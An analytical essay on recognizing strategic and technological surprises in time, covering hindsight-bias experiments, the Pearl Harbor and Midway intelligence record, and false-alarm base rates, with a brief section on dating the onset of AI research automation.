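# Recognizing Technological and Strategic Surprises in Time: The Historical Record and the Onset of AI Research Automation

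## What counts as recognizing a surprise in time

A strategic surprise is an event that decision makers did not expect and that forces a major change of policy. The standard example is the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and for a long time researchers studied mostly surprise attacks. The term now also covers weapons tests, epidemics and inventions. In many of these cases somebody had evidence beforehand, and sometimes somebody understood it and acted on it. Recognition is what has to happen between the first evidence and a response that still helps.

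A technological surprise is a strategic surprise caused by a capability that appears, or is used, earlier or differently than decision makers expected. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution white paper, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) call a surprise strategic if it catches policymakers off guard, upsets the existing order in at least one domain, and requires a major response. For attacks, they also consider who carried out the surprise and with what intent. They think this matters less for technology, which can cause disruption that nobody intended.

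They concede that requiring a response makes the label "somewhat discretionary", because whether a development counts as strategic then depends partly on how policymakers choose to react. A shock that a government ignores does not count, and neither does one that it saw coming and prepared for.

Surprise also depends on the person. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it shocked policymakers in Washington, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. Most AI researchers took it calmly, since public evidence from Chinese publications, patents and commercial activity had suggested that it could. Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute the officials' shock to how seldom they talked to better-informed researchers.

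A technology can surprise at any point in its life. The table condenses their categories and uses their examples. It merges two categories, slow secondary effects and effects that build up when several technologies combine, under "later effects".

| Where the surprise lies | What decision makers failed to expect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | That such a thing was possible | Prions, discovered in 1982: infectious agents without DNA or RNA, which eventually forced changes in food and blood safety |
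| Timing | That it would come so soon | The first Soviet atomic bomb, in August 1949, years ahead of American estimates |
| New application | That people would use it this way | Hobby drones that soldiers in Ukraine use to spot for artillery and drop grenades |
| Diffusion | How fast and how widely it would spread | Facebook, which grew from a students' network into a global source of news in about a decade |
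| Later effects | What it would do elsewhere, or much later | Asbestos, useful in industry and later found to cause cancer |

Langan Riekhof and Lin think that the emergence of a new technology is now less likely to come as a surprise, because so much research is open, and that the larger risk lies in unplanned uses and long-run effects. That seems right for drones and smartphones, but their argument is weaker for any technology that its developers use in-house before they show it to anyone.

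### From evidence to action

Recognition in time takes six steps:

1. Evidence of the coming event exists.
2. Someone collects it.
3. Someone interprets it correctly.
4. A warning reaches a person who can act.
5. That person believes it.
6. Action comes early enough.

A signal is evidence that points to the event that is coming, and noise is evidence that is irrelevant, ambiguous or points to events that will not happen. Interpretation is largely telling the two apart. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, found "warning" used for a mission, a communication and a habit of mind. Here it means a communication to someone able to act, giving the judgement that a harmful event is likely. Receptivity is how ready decision makers are to believe a warning and act on it.

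Similar chains are common in the literature. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, from the US Army War College, uses a version by the scholar Mahnken that runs from collection through interpretation and presentation to a decision, after which leaders may take the right action, the wrong one or none. The list above separates delivery from belief because a leader can read a warning and dismiss it.

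Recognition can succeed at one step and fail at the next. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts in Vietnam detected the Communist buildup but did not expect a major attack during the Tet holiday, so collection worked and interpretation failed. With DeepSeek, researchers interpreted the evidence soundly, but delivery failed. Before COVID-19, many warnings of a global pandemic reached governments, but leaders had more immediate problems and treated a pandemic as improbable.

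An error can also pass through the whole chain. In 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The people who could act received the judgement, believed it and went to war, but American forces found no such programme. Receptivity therefore helps only when the interpretation is right.

Even a good system will often fail somewhere. If evidence exists and each of the other five steps independently has a 90% chance of going well, all five will go well only about 59% of the time. The steps are probably far from independent, though. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that analysis and decision affect each other rather than happening in sequence. Leaders dismiss correct estimates, and what they are willing to hear presumably affects what analysts report. He blamed the major failures mainly on the psychology of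 leaders, which would make belief the weak step. Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) puts much more emphasis on collection, arguing that success depends on precise, tactical intelligence and leaders willing to listen, and less on better analysis or more imagination. Betts and Dahl disagree about where a government should spend its effort, and the answer may well differ between an air raid, which has a target and a date that spies can discover, and a technology, which has neither.

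Recognition is in time if it leaves enough time to respond. The time needed varies, since a fleet can leave harbour in hours while a vaccine takes months. A government can therefore recognize a threat before it arrives and still be late.

### A record made mostly of disasters

Most of what we know about these steps comes from cases that ended badly. Intelligence studies drew much of its energy from the shock Israel suffered in October 1973, according to *Military Strategy Magazine*. A reviewer of Dahl's book wrote in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* that surprise attacks usually lead to committee reports and historical research into what officials knew and when.

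Averted surprises get little of this scrutiny. A foiled plot may stay secret or fail to interest an investigating committee. An attacker who sees the defenders on alert may call off the attack, which makes a correct warning look the same as a false alarm. A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not come, while a miss is a failure to warn of one that does. The Army War College's *War Room*, introducing an interview with Betts, describes thwarted attacks as far more numerous than successful ones. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a list of attacks that did not happen.

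Studying only disasters especially distorts conclusions about whether someone should have heeded a warning. Suppose investigators find a clear warning before each of ten disasters, but the same offices also issued two hundred equally clear warnings over the same years about things that never happened. Each of the 210 warnings then had about a 1 in 21 chance of being right. Files on the ten disasters don't contain the two figures needed to judge a warning, which are the base rate (how often the event happens in comparable periods, before considering new evidence) and the number of false warnings.

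The way blame is assigned also distorts the record, though to a lesser degree. A reviewer remarks in the CIA's *Constructing Cassandra* that policymakers are unlikely ever to admit that the intelligence was right and they did not believe it. Failures of belief may therefore be more common than the official histories suggest.

### What knowing the ending does to the evidence

The other difficulty is that every reader of these files knows what happened next. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied this problem in his doctoral research. He recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced the work. His experiments, published in 1975, are the usual starting point for work on hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was.

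In the first experiment of Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), students read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war the British in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and listed four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group, called Before, read only the passage. Four After groups also read a sentence stating one of the endings as fact, a different one for each group, so three of the four were told something false. Everyone then gave each ending a probability "in the light of the information appearing in the passage", and rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered.

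Fischhoff ran this design six times on four events, for a total of 24 comparisons between people who had been told a given ending and people who had not. Hearing the ending raised the average probability people gave it in all 24. The mean rise was 10.8 percentage points, with a range from 3.6 to 23.4, and the odds roughly doubled. In one run of the Gurkha passage, the Before group gave a British victory 34%, and students told that the British had won gave it 57%. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, against 21% in the Before group.

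The ratings of individual facts bear even more directly on signals and noise. According to the passage, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of importance, students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.78, students who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11, and students who were given no ending rated it 4.28. The same fact looked like a signal or like background depending on the ending that the reader learned afterwards.

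Two further experiments tested whether people can disregard an outcome they know. When Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, the shift was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess how students who had not been told the outcome had answered, it was 8.7. In a separate study with Ruth Beyth, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow and tried, weeks or months later, to remember their predictions. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. This is a reason to trust a dated memorandum over even an honest memoir.

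Fischhoff himself allowed that learning an outcome can justify some revision, since people learn something from it about how such wars go, though nobody can calculate how much for a unique event. The replication record is mixed. FORRT's page on *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts. One, with 890 participants, reproduced the second experiment with an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two lower-profile attempts, in 2024 and 2025, failed. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 papers on the subject, but the findings are not uniform. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, while their memory of their own expectations still shifted towards what had happened.

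Studies also disagree about whether people can correct for the bias. *I knew it all along* summarizes a later Fischhoff study, from 1977, in which the bias persisted even when he explained it to participants and asked them to avoid it. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, though, people who had first judged in hindsight put the real outcome at 59% on average, then at 49% when the instructions asked for a judgement in foresight. So the effect probably exists, its size varies, and the wording of the question can matter a good deal. People would be unwise to rely on willpower to remove it. They would be equally unwise to dismiss every criticism of officials as hindsight, because a ten-point shift does not make an obscure signal obvious, and only 2.1% of Fischhoff's After group called the ending they had heard certain.

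Two habits help with these problems. One is to compare failures with successes. Researchers can't tell whether a trait found in every disaster, such as confusing evidence or rivalry between agencies, explains failure until they check whether it was missing from the successes. Dahl compared Pearl Harbor with Midway, the battle six months later that American intelligence did foresee. *Strategic Studies Quarterly* called this pair his most convincing evidence but found his nine shorter cases cursory.

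The other habit is to judge what people knew at the time from what they wrote at the time. An estimate dated before the event serves the same purpose as Fischhoff's Before group. It also helps to know when each piece of evidence reached the person in question and what other material that person had at the time. A message decoded after the attack, for example, could not have warned the commander.

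### An event without a date

For AI research automation, everyone is still in the Before group. AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of making better AI systems, such as writing code and running experiments. AI companies already hand over a good part of this work, though how much it speeds them up is disputed. Onset is the period when AI's contribution begins to speed up AI progress markedly. One possible result is an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, judged that the gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger such an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

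Unlike an air raid, the onset of AI research automation will have no exact starting time, because AI takes over research task by task and the speed-up would be smooth. Chan and colleagues use a simple model in which AI does all the research. They start from a doubling time (the time a growing quantity takes to double) of 4.5 months for the efficiency of AI software. On their central estimates, each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the next three take roughly 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After the first doubling, progress is about 31% faster than at the start. After the third, ten and a half months in, it is a little more than twice as fast, and after about 17 months it is more than ten times as fast. One observer could reasonably date the onset to the first doubling and another to the third, six months later.

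The real course would be harder to date, because full automation would not arrive on one day either. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and if research gets harder quickly enough, each doubling takes longer and no explosion follows. Chan and colleagues call a precise definition of an intelligence explosion "tricky" and leave it to future work. Outsiders can't simply watch for one either, because companies use their newest systems internally first and keep much of the relevant data to themselves. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build, so waiting until everyone agrees that onset has happened would mean recognizing it too late for them.

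## Telling signals from noise: Pearl Harbor and Midway

At 7:55 on Sunday morning, 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor, the main base of the US Pacific Fleet in Hawaii. They killed about 2,400 Americans and hit all eight battleships in the harbour. Six months later a Japanese fleet set out to capture Midway, an atoll about 1,300 miles north-west of Hawaii, and American carriers were waiting for it. On both occasions Joseph Rochefort headed the Navy's codebreaking unit in Hawaii and Edwin Layton briefed the admiral in command, so the talent of these two men probably does not explain why the Navy was surprised at Pearl Harbor but prepared at Midway.

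### What American officials held in 1941

*Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, a section of the report of the Navy's 1945 Hewitt Inquiry, gives both the day the Japanese sent each message and the day Americans translated it for most of the intercepted messages. The delay between the two is important.

American cryptanalysts could read Purple, the machine cipher that the Japanese Foreign Ministry used for its most important messages to embassies, but they could not read the Japanese navy's codes. To follow the fleet they relied on traffic analysis, which uses call signs and the volume and routing of radio messages to work out who is talking to whom, and roughly where they are, without reading the messages. The Purple decrypts went to the President, the State Department and the service chiefs in Washington. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, did not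 get them. He got warnings that Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, based partly on them. Officials later defended withholding the decrypts from Kimmel by arguing that the Japanese might discover that Americans were reading their codes, that the volume would overload naval communications, and that evaluating the material was Stark's job.

Washington learned from Purple decrypts that war was close. On 5 November the Navy translated a message instructing the Japanese ambassador, Nomura, to complete an agreement with the United States by 25 November. On 22 November the Foreign Ministry moved the deadline to the 29th and added, "After that things are automatically going to happen." It did not tell its own ambassadors what would happen, citing only "reasons beyond your ability to guess".

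By then few people in Washington expected a lasting peace. Abundant evidence supported the rival interpretation, that Japan would move south towards the oil and rubber of South-East Asia. American diplomats estimated in late November that 70,000 Japanese troops were in southern Indochina, and on 2 December the US Asiatic Fleet reported 21 transports in Camranh Bay. These reports were correct, and Japan invaded Malaya, Thailand and the Philippines within hours of the raid on Hawaii. Separating true reports from false ones was therefore not enough, since accurate signals of the southern attacks were noise for anyone trying to foresee the raid.

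Much less evidence pointed to Pearl Harbor itself. On 24 September Japan's Foreign Ministry asked its consul in Honolulu to divide the harbour into five areas and report which warships lay in each, including any that lay side by side. The US Army translated this request on 9 October, and a day later the Navy translated a cable from Honolulu that set up a code for ships' locations. Officers who saw the request mostly took it as a way to shorten telegrams, or as preparation for sabotage or a submarine attack. Japanese consuls reported on shipping everywhere, and in November Americans also translated enquiries about ships and planes at Manila and Seattle. But the Hewitt investigators found the messages about Pearl Harbor more specific than those about other ports. Stark did not pass the Pearl Harbor messages to Kimmel.

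On 27 November Stark sent Kimmel a dispatch that began "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning". He expected an aggressive move within days, against the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula (the neck of land that joins Thailand to Malaya) or possibly Borneo. He did not mention Hawaii, so a reader there could reasonably take it as a warning about somewhere else. The day before, Washington had offered to station 25 Army fighters on Midway and about as many on Wake Island, and had asked Kimmel to carry them there from Oahu on his carriers. Officials who feared an air raid on Oahu would hardly have proposed that. General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, prepared against sabotage by parking his planes wing to wing on the aprons, where sentries could watch them easily.

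Kimmel had also received weaker warnings. On 16 October Stark had called war between Japan and the Soviet Union a strong possibility and an attack on the United States only a possibility, and the next day he wrote privately that he did not believe the Japanese were "going to sail into us". On 28 November the Hawaii codebreaking unit relayed a report that Japan would land on the Kra Isthmus on 1 December, from a source the British considered usually reliable, but no landing took place that day.

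**Locating the Japanese carriers.** The Japanese force assembled at Etorofu in the Kurile Islands, north of the main Japanese islands, and sailed in radio silence in the last week of November. American analysts already disagreed about where the carriers were. Rochefort's unit in Hawaii placed at least one carrier division in the Marshall Islands, while the unit in the Philippines thought all the known carriers of the two main fleets were still in southern Japan. Reports repeatedly placed most of them in "home waters". Commander McCollum, who ran the Far Eastern section of naval intelligence in Washington, took that phrase to include the Kuriles, but Layton and Kimmel did not.

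On 1 December the Japanese navy changed the call signs of all its forces afloat, only a month after the previous change, although earlier sets had lasted six months or more. Kimmel apparently underlined the analysts' comment that the change indicated preparation for large-scale operations. The next day Layton gave him a list of where Japanese units were thought to be, and the list omitted Carrier Divisions 1 and 2. As Layton remembered it, Kimmel asked whether they could be "rounding Diamond Head", the headland outside Honolulu, without his knowing. Layton replied that he hoped someone would have sighted them before then. He guessed that they were refitting near Kure. On 3 December the analysts reported that they had partly identified over 200 of the new call signs, and none belonged to a carrier.

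Such silence could mean that the carriers were at sea and not transmitting, or that they were in port, where ships have little need of long-range radio. Analysts had also lost track of the carriers in July 1941, during the occupation of southern Indochina, and the carriers turned out to have stayed in home waters. Traffic analysis also gave false locations at times. It led both units to place the battleship *Hiei* with the force heading south when it was on its way to Hawaii.

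On 6 December the cryptanalysts decrypted 13 parts of Japan's 14-part reply to the latest American proposal. By the next morning they had the last part, in which Japan declared further negotiation useless. A separate message told Nomura to deliver the full reply at 1 p.m. Washington time on the 7th. The Navy had decrypted this message before 7 a.m. but had no Japanese translator on duty that Sunday, so it sent the Japanese text to the Army. Stark received the translation at about 10:30.

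One o'clock in Washington was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii, a suitable hour for an air raid. It was also 1:30 a.m. in Malaya, where Japanese troops had begun landing about an hour earlier. General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, then sent a warning in which he said he did not know the significance of the hour. The Army's radio could not reach Hawaii that morning, so his staff sent the warning by commercial cable, and Short's headquarters decoded it several hours after the attack.

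At about 7:02 a.m. two privates at the Opana radar station on northern Oahu saw a very large formation roughly 130 miles to the north. They telephoned the information centre, where an inexperienced lieutenant, Kermit Tyler, told them not to worry about it. He knew that American B-17 bombers were due from California on almost the same bearing, and they did arrive, in the middle of the attack. The echo was too large for a dozen bombers, but the privates did not tell him how large it was. A few minutes before the radar contact, an American destroyer had reported attacking a submarine at the harbour entrance. Officers spent the next hour seeking confirmation because earlier submarine reports had been mistaken.

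### Wohlstetter's argument

Drawing on 39 volumes of congressional hearings, Wohlstetter (1962) argued in *Pearl Harbor* that signals were plentiful. Different agencies held them, bureaucratic routine slowed some, and secrecy kept others from the people who needed them. Every signal also competed with others that pointed elsewhere. According to the summary of her account in History News Network's *Could 9-11 Have Been Predicted?* (2002), officials warned the Pacific commanders several times about a Japanese invasion of Siberia, and other warnings concerned the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and, most often, the Panama Canal. An analyst in November 1941 could not discard these warnings as an investigator who knows the outcome can, and, in Wohlstetter's words, "a good deal of evidence" supported "all the wrong interpretations".

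On the morning of 7 December, Americans translated a message in which a Japanese diplomat in Budapest reported a British announcement that "a state of war would break out on the 7th". The date matched the attack on Pearl Harbor, but the war was between Britain and Hungary. Someone searching the files afterwards could easily have mistaken the message for a missed signal, and someone reading the pile that day had no quick way to know which messages of this sort to ignore.

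The other half of her argument is that when evidence is ambiguous, people notice the signals that fit what they already think likely. In his foreword to the book, the economist Thomas Schelling described how planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable: a contingency that nobody has seriously considered looks strange, what looks strange seems improbable, and so nobody considers it seriously. He called the result a "poverty of expectations". The passage quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) also includes more ordinary failings, such as neglecting dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, and failing to rise to the occasion until sure that it is the occasion.

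The claim about expectation needs qualifying, because Americans had imagined this very attack. Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, passed on a rumour of it in January 1941, though there were several false alarms about Pearl Harbor, according to the Hoover Institution's *Pearl Harbor and US Intelligence*. The same month, the Secretary of the Navy wrote that a war with Japan could easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet there. In March, General Frederick Martin and Admiral Patrick Bellinger, who commanded the Army's and the Navy's aircraft in Hawaii, described a dawn raid by carriers as the most likely and most dangerous form of attack on Oahu. But the idea did not shape how officials read the traffic in November. Bellinger later testified that he never saw the war warning of 27 November or learned what was in it, because Kimmel had not passed it to him. That failure had nothing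 to do with noise, and it may be the easiest in the record to correct.

Some analysts also blame prejudice. Northridge's *Pearl Harbor*, an article for CIA officers, blamed the misreading on national stereotypes and wishful thinking. This is compatible with Wohlstetter's account, since a low opinion of Japanese skill is one source of low expectations.

A minority of writers, usually called revisionists, hold instead that President Roosevelt provoked the attack or knowingly let it happen. Part of their case is the "winds message". Japan had arranged to announce a break in relations by inserting a false weather report into its news broadcasts. Captain Laurence Safford, who had run the Navy's codebreaking section in Washington, testified that his staff intercepted the report signalling a break with the United States around 4 December and that the copies later disappeared. Captain Alvin Kramer,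 who had distributed the decrypts, had no memory of such a message when someone first mentioned it to him in 1944. He recalled one after Safford supplied details, and by 1945 he believed that it had probably concerned Britain. His recollection changed much as those of Fischhoff's subjects did. The Hewitt investigators pointed out that even a genuine message would have added nothing to the war warning.

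### A harbour too shallow for torpedoes

One technical expectation was that Pearl Harbor was too shallow for aerial torpedoes. A torpedo dropped from an aircraft plunges before it rises to its running depth, so in shallow water it sticks in the bottom. On the night of 11 November 1940, 21 British biplanes from a single carrier attacked the Italian fleet in harbour at Taranto, where the water was 84 to 90 feet deep, and put three battleships out of action, mostly with torpedoes. American officers studied the raid, and Stark asked whether the ships at Pearl Harbor needed protective nets. In February 1941 he told Kimmel that a successful drop needed at least about 75 feet of water. Pearl Harbor was about 40 feet deep, and nets would have obstructed ships in the crowded anchorage, so the Navy did without them.

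In June the Navy Department revised its view, concluding that shallow water alone did not protect an anchored ship, because American and British torpedoes had made much shallower dives in tests. It still considered attacks likelier in 60 feet of water or more. Pearl Harbor was shallower than that, so no one installed torpedo nets. Japanese engineers meanwhile fitted wooden fins to their standard aerial torpedo, which kept it from rolling and diving deep, and pilots practised very low drops in a bay that resembled Pearl Harbor. The last modified torpedoes reached the carriers shortly before they sailed. Torpedoes did most of the damage to the battleships moored along the outer side of Battleship Row.

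This was a modest technological surprise, since the weapon was familiar and a small modification removed its known limit. The Americans mistakenly assumed that the enemy's equipment could perform no better than their own. This assumption also made the ship reports look less alarming, because a map of berths is much less useful to an attacker who cannot use torpedoes.

### Kahn's objection

David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, argued that the signals were not there to find (Kahn 1991). According to him, no intercept available before the attack contained anything about a raid on Pearl Harbor, so the United States had failed to collect intelligence rather than to analyse it. He thought that uncovering the plan would have required spies in Tokyo, reconnaissance of the Japanese fleet and far more codebreakers, all years earlier.

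Much of the dated record supports him. The Americans read only one channel well, and it carried messages to Japanese ambassadors whose government had not told them about the attack. The naval plan travelled by hand or in naval codes. The most important code, which the Americans called JN-25, replaced each word or phrase with a number and then disguised that number by adding another from a second book. To read a message, a cryptanalyst had to find the indicator that showed where in the second book the sender had started, subtract the added numbers, and then work out what the code groups meant. *Breaking of JN-25* (Oleson, 2021) quotes the historian Stephen Budiansky's finding, from the monthly reports of the U.S. Navy's codebreakers, that at the time of the attack they had not read a single JN-25 message from the previous 12 months.

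Comparing Tokyo's requests across ports would help decide between the two explanations. If Tokyo had asked its consuls in Manila and Panama for the same grid of berths, the Honolulu request would mean little, and Kahn would be right to dismiss it. The Hewitt finding that the Honolulu messages were more specific somewhat supports Wohlstetter. But the investigators already knew the outcome, and even an unusually detailed interest in a harbour doesn't reveal the date or means of an attack.

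A cleaner test would be to give people the intercepts in the order officials received them, with the places disguised, and ask where Japan would strike. If few ranked the disguised Hawaii high, the signal was missing, but if many did, officials had misread what they held. The 1941 decrypts would make this test possible, though the attack is so famous that it would be hard to disguise.

The messages that the Americans had intercepted but not yet read matter most, and they fit neither account neatly. On 2 December Tokyo asked the Honolulu consul to report daily on warships and to say whether there were barrage balloons above the harbour or nets around the ships. The Army's station in Hawaii intercepted the request and sent it to Washington, apparently by mail, where the Army translated it on 30 December. On 6 December the consul replied that he saw "considerable opportunity left to take advantage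 for a surprise attack", and that he was still investigating the lack of torpedo nets. An Army station in San Francisco intercepted the reply and sent it to Washington by teletype the same day, but translators didn't finish it until the 8th. Safford thought cryptanalysts could have decrypted it in about an hour and a half.

That last message has no innocent explanation. If analysts had read it on Saturday night, they would have known the place and method of the attack, though not the hour. The message had already been intercepted, but decoding was delayed because the codebreakers were working on the 14-part reply in the higher-grade diplomatic cipher. That Saturday afternoon, a Navy translator, Mrs Edgers, completed a rough translation of the consulate's plan to signal ship movements with lights in beach houses, but her section put it aside under the pressure of the same work.

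So Kahn seems right that almost nothing officials had read distinguished Hawaii from the other targets. But Wohlstetter's point about expectation helps explain why they had read so little. People who expected the decisive evidence to come through the embassy gave its traffic priority over the consul's. Expectations can thus mislead when someone decides which messages to translate first, before any analyst weighs them. The same goes for JN-25. Navy analysts who went back to the stored intercepts in 1945 and 1946 found that some concerned practice torpedo attacks on anchored ships. More cryptanalysts in 1941 might have read these in time, but the code was hard and the Navy had several theatres to cover.

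Earlier reading might not have saved the fleet. The Hewitt investigators called it speculative whether Marshall's cable could have arrived in time and what Kimmel or Short would have done with it.

### How the codebreakers identified Midway

After the attack, Rochefort's unit, known as Station Hypo, concentrated on JN-25. According to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025), from a history site named after the unit, the codebreakers could still read only a small portion of the traffic when they began issuing daily assessments in the spring of 1942. Even that helped a great deal, because these were the Japanese navy's own operational messages.

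By May the analysts knew that a large operation was coming in the central Pacific, against a place the Japanese called AF. The Japanese navy used pairs of letters for places, and pairs beginning with A stood for American ones. Parker, in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*, a short article for the National Security Agency (NSA), writes that the unit on Corregidor in the Philippines first matched AF to Midway on 13 March. The unit in Hawaii agreed soon afterwards, and a third unit, in Melbourne, agreed in April.

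Officials in Washington were less sure. Between 15 and about 21 May, the Navy's codebreaking headquarters and perhaps the War Plans staff thought that AF might be Samoa, the US West Coast or Hawaii again. According to Pruitt, writing for the History Channel, Commander Redman in Washington and others also suspected an attack in the South Pacific, on Port Moresby, New Caledonia or Fiji. These were reasonable candidates because Japan had planned to take all three.

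In mid-May Rochefort asked his staff how they could verify the match. Jasper Holmes, who had worked at the University of Hawaii before the war, knew that Midway depended on distilled sea water. He proposed that Hawaii use the undersea cable, which the Japanese could not overhear, to order the garrison to report by radio, in plain English, that its distilling equipment had broken down. Joseph Finnegan, a linguist in the unit, expected Japanese listeners on Wake Island to pick up the report and pass it to Tokyo, and they did. On 22 May the Melbourne unit reported a decrypted message in which naval intelligence in Tokyo announced that AF had only enough water for two weeks.

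The method worked because the rival hypotheses predicted different things. If AF had meant Samoa, the Japanese would have reported the water shortage under a different pair of letters. Nobody in 1941 had evidence of this kind. The consul's ship reports were about as likely if Japan was only watching the American fleet as if it planned to bomb it. The water message also let Rochefort's group produce a signal instead of waiting for one. It established what AF meant, but not whether the Japanese were sending false orders to mislead the Americans, which some officers also feared.

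The story shows that the record can be thin even for a success. Parker had written in an earlier history that "no direct evidence" existed for the trick, because he found no order for it in the Pacific Fleet's files. Donald Showers, a retired admiral, then wrote to Parker that he had sat at the next desk when Holmes proposed it, though Showers and Holmes remembered different desks. The Melbourne report of 22 May settles the main point, since its author, writing at the time, noted that Midway's message, if genuine, would confirm the identification.

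### Why Nimitz believed them

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had replaced Kimmel, had to decide before he could be certain. According to an NSA account, he could not commit scarce forces on a hunch, and the water message resolved his doubt. But the order of events suggests that the message did more to convince Washington than Nimitz, since he had called Task Force 16, his two available carriers, back from the South Pacific about a week before the Melbourne report.

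Nimitz had reasons to trust the unit before the test. In early May the codebreakers had given advance notice of a Japanese operation against Port Moresby, and American carriers had met it in the Coral Sea. He could therefore judge their forecasts against a recent result, which Kimmel never could. Their estimates were also specific. According to the introduction to Parker (1993), *A Priceless Advantage*, Nimitz had solid figures for the size of the enemy force, its direction and the date of the attack, and used them to argue against the alternatives that officers in Washington proposed. Layton even predicted the bearing and distance at which search planes would find the Japanese carriers on the morning of 4 June, and was very nearly right.

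Preparing needlessly would also have done less harm than failing to prepare. *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford, 2020) quotes an argument from the debate that if the fleet prepared for 3 June and nothing happened, "we may look silly", but the ships could refuel and return to their stations, whereas an unanswered attack would be Pearl Harbor over again. Safford was a partisan in the Navy's quarrels over who deserved credit, so his judgements of the people involved call for some caution, but his dates for the ships are less contentious. Task Force 16 left Pearl Harbor on 28 May, the damaged *Yorktown* finished its repairs on the 30th, and the two groups met at sea on 2 June. The Japanese lost four carriers in the battle and the Americans one. Nimitz gave communications intelligence a "major share of the credit", although victory also took dive-bomber pilots and a good deal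 of luck.

### Dahl's conclusion and its limits

These two cases are the core of Dahl's argument that preventing a surprise takes both precise tactical warning and receptive leaders. In a talk summarized in START's *Dr. Erik Dahl speaks about intelligence failure*, he also disputed the common complaint that there is too little long-range, big-picture intelligence. Before Pearl Harbor, the Americans had good big-picture intelligence, as the war warning shows, but it did not help. At Midway, they had intelligence on the place and date of the attack, and a commander willing to act on it.

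The comparison is useful because much stayed the same, including the enemy, the ocean, the intelligence officer and the head of the codebreaking unit, though quite a lot changed.

| | December 1941 | June 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Japanese naval code | Unread | Partly read |
| What analysts could tell the admiral | War is near, probably in the south | The target, the date and the approximate force |
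| Way to check | Long-range air searches, with too few planes to cover every direction | The water message |
| Recent record of the forecasts | Several alarms without an attack | A correct forecast before the Coral Sea |
| Political setting | Peace, with orders to let Japan strike first | Six months of open war |

With only two cases and this many differences, the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. It also can't separate precision from receptivity, because precise warnings make people receptive. Kimmel seems to have taken intelligence seriously. He initialled the daily summaries, marked the important sentence about the call signs and asked the right question about the missing carriers. In October he had sent patrol planes and submarines to the outlying islands after a much vaguer alert. He might have acted on a warning as good as the one Nimitz got. But he kept the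 war warning from Bellinger, who commanded the patrol planes, and did not order a search to the north, an omission the Japanese consul noticed and reported.

Dahl's readers draw different lessons from Pearl Harbor and Midway. According to a review for Air University Press, he finds that information was available, analysed and presented in both cases, and that the main difference was in the decision makers. An essay on E-International Relations, citing his book, mentions several specific tactical warnings around Hawaii before the attack, though most of the warnings were general. If "specific" covers the radar contact and the submarine, then Pearl Harbor had tactical warning, and the problem was that it came less than 75 minutes before the attack. If it means a place and a date delivered in time to move ships, there was no such warning. On that stricter definition, Dahl's view is close to Kahn's,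 and his advice amounts to collecting better intelligence.

Receptivity also helps only when leaders can act on a warning. Another review for Air University Press objects that Dahl does not explain how American policymakers could have prevented the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, however willing they were to listen. Even at Pearl Harbor, the obvious response to a few hours' notice, sending the fleet to sea, might have gone badly. Nimitz later argued that the Japanese could have sunk Kimmel's slow battleships in deep water with far greater loss of life, whereas in the harbour crews could be rescued and the Navy raised and repaired most of the ships. Torpedo nets, more patrol planes and a properly staffed radar centre would have helped more, but they took weeks or months to arrange. Kimmel would have had to order them based on the vague warnings, and wearing out patrol planes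 on searches would have left him fewer for the war he expected to fight.

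## When to sound the alarm: false alarms, the 1973 war and the limits of reform

In November 1941, Kimmel had to decide whether to act on vague warnings, which would have worn out patrol planes that he expected to need. Anyone who watches for attacks faces a similar choice, usually with evidence that fits several explanations. They can raise an alarm before a real attack (a hit), raise a false alarm, miss an attack, or correctly stay silent in a quiet week, which nobody records.

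### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an attack comes in 1 week out of 100. A warning office catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 5% of quiet weeks. Over 10,000 weeks there are 100 attacks, and the office warns of 90 of them. In the 9,900 quiet weeks it raises 495 false alarms. So 90 of its 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%.

A minister who gets an alarm from this office should expect a quiet week. Quiet weeks are 99 times as common as weeks with an attack, so false alarms in 5% of them far outnumber the 90 attacks that the office catches. The alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of an attack from 1% to 15%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.1%.

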